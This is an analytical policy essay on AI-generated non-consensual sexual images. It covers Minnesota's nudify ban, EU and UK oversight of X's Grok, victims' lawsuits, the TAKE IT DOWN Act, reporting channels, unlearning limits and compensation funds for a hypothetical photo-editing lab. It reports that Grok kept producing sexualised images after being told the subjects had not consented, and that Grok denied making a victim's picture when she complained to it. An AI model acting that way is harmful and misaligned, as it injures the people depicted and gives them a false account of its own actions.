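Minnesota's law, by contrast, requires no assessment. Since August 1, 2026, it has banned apps and websites that let users make nude or sexualised pictures of people without their consent. Companies can face a $500,000 penalty for each unlawful access or download, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). A single picture of one person can therefore cost a company more than many assessments would. If the photo editor produced one unlawful picture a month in Minnesota, the lab could owe $6 million a year.

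xAI sued the state in July and asked the federal court to stop the law from taking effect. It argued that the law restricts speech because of its content and could cover shirtless men, harmless swimwear pictures and satire. One of its examples was a picture of two politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. It also calculated that a company whose users made 100,000 such pictures would owe $50 billion.

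Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law at the end of July and again in early September. He found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm while the case continued, and that the balance of harms strongly favoured the state. His rulings leave the law in force but don't settle whether it violates the First Amendment.

The sumo picture is a good objection to a vague law. The EU's ban handles such cases better because it defines which body parts count and excludes cartoonish pictures. The right size for the penalty is harder to judge. A very large penalty could lead a lab to block every picture of a person in Minnesota, including the legitimate edits that the team wants to protect. A small one could cost the lab less than a good filter. Minnesota's penalty at least rises with the number of pictures, whereas the DSA's maximum fine depends on the company's turnover.

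### Do assessment duties change products?

X's reports are the best evidence that platforms' risk assessments overlook non-users. According to Vergnolle, one report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". X's discussion of protecting minors dealt mostly with users' ages and children's access to the platform, which overlooks a child who has no account but whose photograph someone else uploads. Vergnolle also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

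The DSA has required audits from the start, but X's reports still left out Grok. An auditor who checks only whether a company assessed the risks it listed will miss any risks the company left out. The audits in Illinois could miss them too unless auditors can question the scope of the assessment.

Defenders of these duties can point to changes at X. During the Grok investigation, Ofcom found that some accounts without age verification could still reach pornography on X, and the company fixed this immediately. X separately agreed in May 2026 to review reports of hate and terrorist content faster and to send performance data every quarter for a year, according to Ofcom (2026). It met the targets for review times in its first report, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, gave X as an early example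 of a company that "has changed" in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

These changes are real, but they followed questions from a regulator that could demand documents and impose fines, and none came from X's own risk assessment. They also dealt more with pornography, hate and terrorism than with the people in Grok's pictures. The News International cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised images of people after users told it that the subjects had not consented. X restricted Grok's editing in January, but several governments were pressing it at once, so nobody can tell how much the Online Safety Act contributed.

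The evidence may also understate the value of assessments. If a company cancels a feature because its own assessment looked bad, outsiders probably never hear of it, while failures make the news. Even a poor assessment can help a regulator, because it records what the company believed and when. Without the duty in Article 34, the Commission would have had to prove directly that Grok caused harm, and could not also have asked why X hadn't examined that risk.

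Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed the nudification ban or should have enforced the DSA properly instead. Enforcement might have been enough for X, but the DSA's assessment duty applies only to very large services, and most nudification sites are far too small for it. When an AI system is part of a very large platform, Regulation 2026/1744 makes the DSA assessment the starting point for examining the system under the AI Act too. A platform that leaves its chatbot out of that assessment therefore weakens the first check under both laws.

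A lab can make its assessment harder to reduce to box-ticking by including a forecast that could turn out wrong. X's "low risk item" includes no number to compare with the outcome, but the photo-editing team forecast 40 sexualised pictures a month. If the lab finds 400, a regulator can see that either the tests or the safeguards were poor, and can ask which. The team should finish the assessment before launch and attach a list of every feature it left out, with the reason for each. A company that left out a chatbot able to edit any photograph on the platform would then at least have to explain why.

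## Giving non-users a voice and a remedy

Non-users need a way to influence a system's release and to get help if it harms them. A lab can complete most legally required assessments without speaking to anyone it might harm. A teenager may first contact the lab after a fake picture of her has spread around her school, and then find that the report form requires an account.

### Who can speak for people nobody can name yet

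The photo-editing team can hear from people in a similar position to its future victims, or from people who will argue on the victims' behalf. It can't invite the victims themselves, because nobody knows yet who they will be.

| Method | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survivor and victim-support organisations | They know how abuse happens and what helps afterwards | They have few staff and hear mostly from people who seek help |
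| Paid panel of people who have been harmed | Members give first-hand detail over several months | The lab picks the members, and the work may distress them |
| Citizens' jury, chosen by lot | Ordinary people hear evidence and weigh benefits against harms | It takes weeks and will rarely include a victim |
| Staff advocate for non-users | The advocate can read every test result and attend every meeting | The lab pays the advocate's salary |

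If one in 20,000 people in users' pictures becomes a victim, a jury of 24 has about a one in 830 chance of including a victim. A jury is therefore better suited to questions of value, such as whether harm to non-users should count five times as much, than to providing practical knowledge. For that, the team should start with organisations that help victims. These organisations may sue a lab that doesn't consult them. Offlimits (2026), a Dutch organisation that helps victims of online abuse, served a writ on xAI and X that February.

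What participants can change matters more than who attends. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) argues that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". The paper ranks participation on a ladder of eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials only try to win people over or "cure" them of their complaints. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people can hear and be heard, but officials still decide. Only on the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, can people change the outcome.

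A lab informs a helpline when it tells it the launch date, and consults it when it asks for comments it is free to ignore. The lab could form a partnership by signing an agreement, before testing starts, that lets a child-protection organisation and a domestic-abuse organisation each postpone the full release by 30 days. The lab would have to answer their objections publicly before going ahead.

One objection is that these organisations answer to victims and have no reason to count the benefits to users. This is a good argument against giving them a veto, but not against letting them impose a delay, because the lab still makes the decision. The lab should pay them the same fee whatever they advise and let them publish their views.

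A staff advocate is the only one of these options that can start immediately. In the invented decision record, Daniel Weir dissented because he happened to notice a gap in the tests. An advocate would be formally responsible for looking for such gaps, with access to the test results and the right to take an objection to the board.

### What labs have done so far

No AI lab seems to have published a case in which likely victims could delay or change a release. One of the nearest examples is from 2023, when Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The two organizations trained an experimental model on the results, and it showed less social bias than a model trained on Anthropic's own rules. The participants influenced the model, but they represented the general public rather than likely victims, and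 the experiment did not decide whether a model was released.

In October 2025, OpenAI stopped its video app Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after King's estate complained about disrespectful videos. The estate got the product changed, but only after launch, and few families have an estate that can get OpenAI's attention.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn of "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). A company can hold workshops, use the participants' unpaid work and present the product as something the community approved. A photograph of survivors at the lab's office would be good publicity even if the editor didn't change. The lab can make this harder by publishing what the participants asked for, what it changed and what it refused. If it changed nothing, the consultation wasn't necessarily a sham, since the design may already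 have been good, but participants who disagree can point to the requests the lab refused.

### Hidden only from the person who reported it

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X on November 18, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the complaint at length. The complaint alleges that X users had Grok alter a photograph she had posted, and that Grok showed her in lingerie, removed her hijab and wrote a racial slur on her forehead.

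She reported the pictures around January 2. According to the complaint, X did not remove them immediately, and they were "hidden from Plaintiff's view while remaining viewable to all other users". Ten days later, police advised her to make her account private. Some of the pictures were allegedly still public on March 20. These allegations are unproven, and xAI had not commented by November 19, according to Estadão's *Muçulmana processa X por montagens do Grok que removem hijab*.

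Hiding a post from whoever reports it makes sense for spam, because the reporter is a reader who doesn't want to see it. But a person shown in a fake picture is harmed when other people see it. If the allegation is right, X gave a depicted person a remedy designed for readers, which may also have made it look as if the pictures were gone. A lab can test for this in a minute by reporting a harmless picture and then opening its address in a logged-out browser.

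The South Carolina woman leading a proposed class action against xAI alleges that X's support team refused to remove a picture of her, according to *Grok Lawsuit Alleges xAI has Intentionally Capitalized on Sexually Explicit, Non-Consensual AI*. She then complained to Grok, which denied having made the picture. It stayed up for three days, while she worried that her employer would see it and think she had posted it.

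An experiment suggests that such failures were common on X. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes how Qiwei Li and colleagues at the University of Michigan and elsewhere uploaded 50 AI-generated nudes of fictional people to X. They reported half as copyright violations and half through X's own form for non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the other 25 within three weeks. Given no removals in 25 attempts, the form's true success rate was probably below about 12%.

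Li concludes that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own policies. But copyright claims are a poor substitute for those policies, because the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to the person who took it, who may be a former partner.

### Forty-eight hours to remove a picture

The experiment took place before American law gave people shown in intimate pictures a faster removal route of their own. Since May 19, 2026, the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has required platforms to remove an intimate picture, real or fake, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone acting on their behalf. The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the picture, and a statement that the person did not consent. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty and can seek $53,088 per violation, according to its *Take It Down Act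 enforcement starts now* (2026).

The law explicitly addresses publication but leaves out much of what an AI lab does. It covers services that mainly host what users post, or that regularly publish intimate pictures without consent. A photo editor that returns its results privately probably fits neither description, so the duty would fall on the app where a pupil posts the picture. The law also covers a fake only if it is intimate and looks authentic. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out that pictures of people in bikinis or lingerie, like many of those Grok made, technically don't qualify.

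Platforms must also make "reasonable efforts" to remove known identical copies, though Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that no one has clarified what counts as reasonable. Platforms usually search for copies with a hash, a short code that software computes from a file. StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets adults compute the hash on their own phone, so the picture never leaves it. Participating platforms then check uploads against the hash. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a similar service for pictures of minors.

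Some hashes change completely when a single pixel changes. Others, called perceptual hashes, stay similar when the picture is resized or compressed. Neither kind helps much against an image generator, because an abuser can make a new picture of the same person in a few seconds, and that picture will have a new hash.

Unlike platforms, the photo editor's lab can match the *source* photograph. Once it confirms a report, it can store a perceptual hash of the picture the abuser uploaded and refuse to edit that picture again. Matching faces could also stop an abuser who switches to another photograph, but it would produce many false matches. Suppose the lab checks 4 million pictures a month against 1,000 protected faces, with one false match per million comparisons. It would make 4 billion comparisons and get 4,000 false matches, 100 times the 40 sexualised pictures it expects. A false match does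 little harm if it only switches on a stricter filter, but the lab would also hold face data on 1,000 people who have already had their privacy violated. It should match photographs by default and faces only for people who ask for it.

Removal also can't reach everything. Much of this material circulates in private groups that victims can't see, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that after a major deepfake site closed, activity on other sites grew and stayed higher. It found no evidence that those sites took anything down, though the study covers a period before platforms had to comply with the 48-hour rule. Preventing the editor from making these images avoids the difficulty of removing them.

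### A channel that needs no account

FTC guidance for platforms covers some of what a lab's reporting channel needs, including an easy way for people without accounts to file a report. Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms in May 2026 and found a way to report fake nudes on all but one. For five of them, it found no link that worked without logging in, although two of the five said they were about to add one. Ads for paid removal services can also push the free reporting forms down in search results.

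The photo editor's form should be public and accept a link, a screenshot or a description. It should never ask anyone to upload a sexual picture of a child. It also shouldn't require people to accept the lab's terms of service. Fortune (2026) reports that X's owner is already using its terms against Ashley St. Clair, who says she is suing over pictures made of her without her consent, not over her own use of the platform.

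An AI assistant could help people fill in the form. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) describes a pilot in which a chatbot questions a survivor, summarises the answers, asks for confirmation and drafts a formal report. In one sample report, the chatbot entered an accusation under "Location of the Incident": "Unknown, assumed to involve the ex-partner". The survivor therefore needs to check the draft as well as the summary.

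Proving identity is difficult because the obvious proof, a passport and a fresh photograph, gives more private material to the company that made the fake. The company can ask for less when a mistake would be easy to reverse. A signed statement is enough to hide a picture for a few days, just as it is enough for a request under the Take It Down Act. Before a permanent block, a helpline could vouch for the person, or the person could do a live face check on their own phone.

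The class action shows how much anonymity matters to victims. In May 2026, xAI asked the court to make the women use their real names, arguing that they hadn't shown they needed pseudonyms to protect their privacy (Law360, *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al*, 2026). The judge refused on July 30, finding their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable (Kim, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, 2026). A lab's own complaint process should not require victims to reveal more about their identity than a court does.

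How fast the lab has to act depends on the harm. These deadlines are suggestions.

| Report | First action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A sexual picture on the lab's own service | Hide it from everyone, then review | 1 hour |
| A user who seems to be planning violence | A trained employee reads the conversation and decides on a police referral | 1 hour |
| A cloned voice or persona in a current scam | Suspend it and preserve the records | 1 day |
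| A false accusation of a crime | Block that accusation about that person while checking it | 2 days |
| Another false or private detail | Investigate and reply | 30 days |

Reports about violence need special care because the lab may have to search users' private chats for the target's name to find the relevant conversation. A violent husband could also pose as a target to find out whether his wife has asked a chatbot for help. The lab should therefore ask for evidence of a threat, and should never reveal in its reply whether it found a conversation.

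The lab should keep a sealed record of what it removes, where the law allows, because the police may need it. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms representing a group of young people whose photographs Grok allegedly turned into abuse images, claims that xAI obstructed a police investigation.

Every report should get a number and a reply that states what the lab did, or why it did nothing. People should be able to choose how often they receive further updates, because the updates can be painful. *LCHB Files Class Action OBO Minor Victims* (2026) reports that three victims will be notified for the rest of their lives whenever their images turn up in a criminal case, and calls each notice "a fresh wave of trauma". If the lab refuses a request, someone who had no part in the decision should hear the appeal. A user whose picture the lab blocked needs the same right to appeal.

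Finally, the team should compare each confirmed case with its list of affected groups, its tests and its forecast. Under the rule it set before launch, the team would suspend editing of images of people after one confirmed sexual image of a child, whether the image came from the daily sample or from a report. Other cases become new tests that the next release has to pass. Rakova and Dobbe call for meaningful access to redress, which is easier to provide if complaints reach the people who decide on releases.

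### Correcting a model that has no record to correct

In Europe, people a chatbot has described falsely can use the GDPR, the data protection law behind Holmen's complaint, to request correction and in some cases erasure. The organisation normally has a month to respond. People shown in fake pictures can also use data protection law. The British lawmaker Jess Asato is suing xAI partly under the UK version of the GDPR, and argues that xAI is responsible for how it designed and trained Grok and for the images Grok published, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026).

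A bank can correct a wrong birth date by changing one field in a database, but a language model has no such field, and the parameters behind one association also affect its other answers. According to a complaint that noyb filed in 2024, a public figure asked OpenAI to correct or erase a wrong birth date, and the company replied that it could only block answers, which would also block everything else about that person. OpenAI's form for removal requests has asked for the prompts that produced the answer, which someone who hears from a landlord that "the AI said you were sued" doesn't have.

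Retraining a large model for each complaint would be far too expensive. Researchers have therefore developed "unlearning", which adjusts a trained model so that it stops producing particular information, though the information may remain in the model. Zhang and colleagues tested several methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). With methods designed to remove material while keeping the model useful, models retained 21% of that material on average. When the researchers compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%.

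For now, the lab can block the false claim in the assistant's answers, correct any search source it controls, and add the case to its permanent tests. If the assistant answers 300 varied questions about the person without repeating the claim, the claim probably appears in fewer than 1% of such answers. The lab should rerun the test on every new model, since the error may return. It should also tell the person that it has suppressed the claim but not erased it. None of this works for copies of an open-weight model that other people already run.

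### True statements that someone wants removed

Any process for removing false statements can also be misused to remove true ones. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories reported that the Spanish reputation firm Eliminalia had used false copyright complaints, among other methods, to suppress articles about its clients, some of whom had criminal convictions. A convicted fraudster could similarly report a chatbot's accurate answer as defamation.

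The Take It Down Act offers weak protection against wrongful removals. It gives people whose posts are removed no right to appeal, sets no penalty for bad-faith requests, and protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the incentive is "just remove it, remove it, remove it". She worries most about trans people, sex workers who publish consensual pictures, and political speech. President Trump has told Congress that he plans to use the law for himself.

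When someone reports a nude image, the lab should hide it first and check afterwards. If it wrongly hides a consensual nude for two days, someone may lose income, but if it leaves a fake one up for two days, the victim's whole school may see it. For a statement about a conviction, court records can usually settle the matter, so the lab should check within days and require evidence from a politician or company before blocking anything for longer. People who repeatedly file false reports should lose fast treatment. The lab could also give researchers copies of the requests with private details removed, as Google does with copyright complaints through the Lumen database.

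### What to publish

Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* suggests that platforms publish how many removal requests they receive, how many they reject, how long removal takes and how many removals they later reverse. A lab should also publish the share of reports that come from non-users. If that share is close to zero, the most likely explanation is that non-users can't find the form.

A median response time can hide the worst cases. A lab that handles 60 of 100 reports within two hours and the rest after three weeks can truthfully publish a median below two hours, so it should also publish the time within which it resolves 90% of reports. Neither figure includes the time a person spends looking for the form before reporting, which may be a week.

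The lab can estimate how many victims never report with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose the lab confirms 40 cases in a year, a group of helplines knows of 50 involving the same editor, and 10 cases appear on both lists. The lab has found 10 of the helplines' 50 cases, or a fifth. If it finds a fifth of all cases, its 40 represent about 200. The true number is probably higher, because people who contact a helpline are probably more likely to contact the lab, and the method assumes they aren't. The lab and the helplines can match their lists by picture hashes, without exchanging names.

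### Who pays

Removing a picture doesn't compensate the victim for therapy or a lost job. Al-Khatahtbeh is asking for $1,500 to $50,000 per violation under a California law, or up to $250,000 if the court finds malice. But lawsuits are slow, and xAI has asked to move the class action to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings, according to KQED. The Take It Down Act makes convicted publishers pay restitution but doesn't make platforms pay victims. Fines don't normally go to victims either, and the largest one described so far is on hold because an appeals court has paused Minnesota's law while xAI appeals, according to Bot Mutiny.

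A compensation fund would be faster. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s. Its money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, and injured people don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. If the photo editor harmed 200 people a year even with its safeguard, and the lab paid each of them $25,000, the fund would cost $5 million a year, or 50 cents per user. Without the safeguard, there would be 2,000 victims and the fund would cost $50 million, so the lab would have a financial reason to keep improving the safeguard.

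The claimant would have to prove that this editor made the picture, so the lab would need to mark its pictures invisibly or keep a record of their hashes. Critics could object that a fund lets a company pay to go on harming people. That is a danger if the payments are small or if victims have to give up their right to sue, so the fund should let victims keep that right and deduct its payment from any later award. The fund should also not replace the limit at which the lab withdraws the editor.

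Insurance could spread the cost of rare, very large claims, and an insurer might demand better tests before it covers a release. But insurers have been cautious. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer pays only when the lab is liable, so insurance does little for people who can't prove who harmed them. A fund can help them only if the lab can identify the picture from its records.
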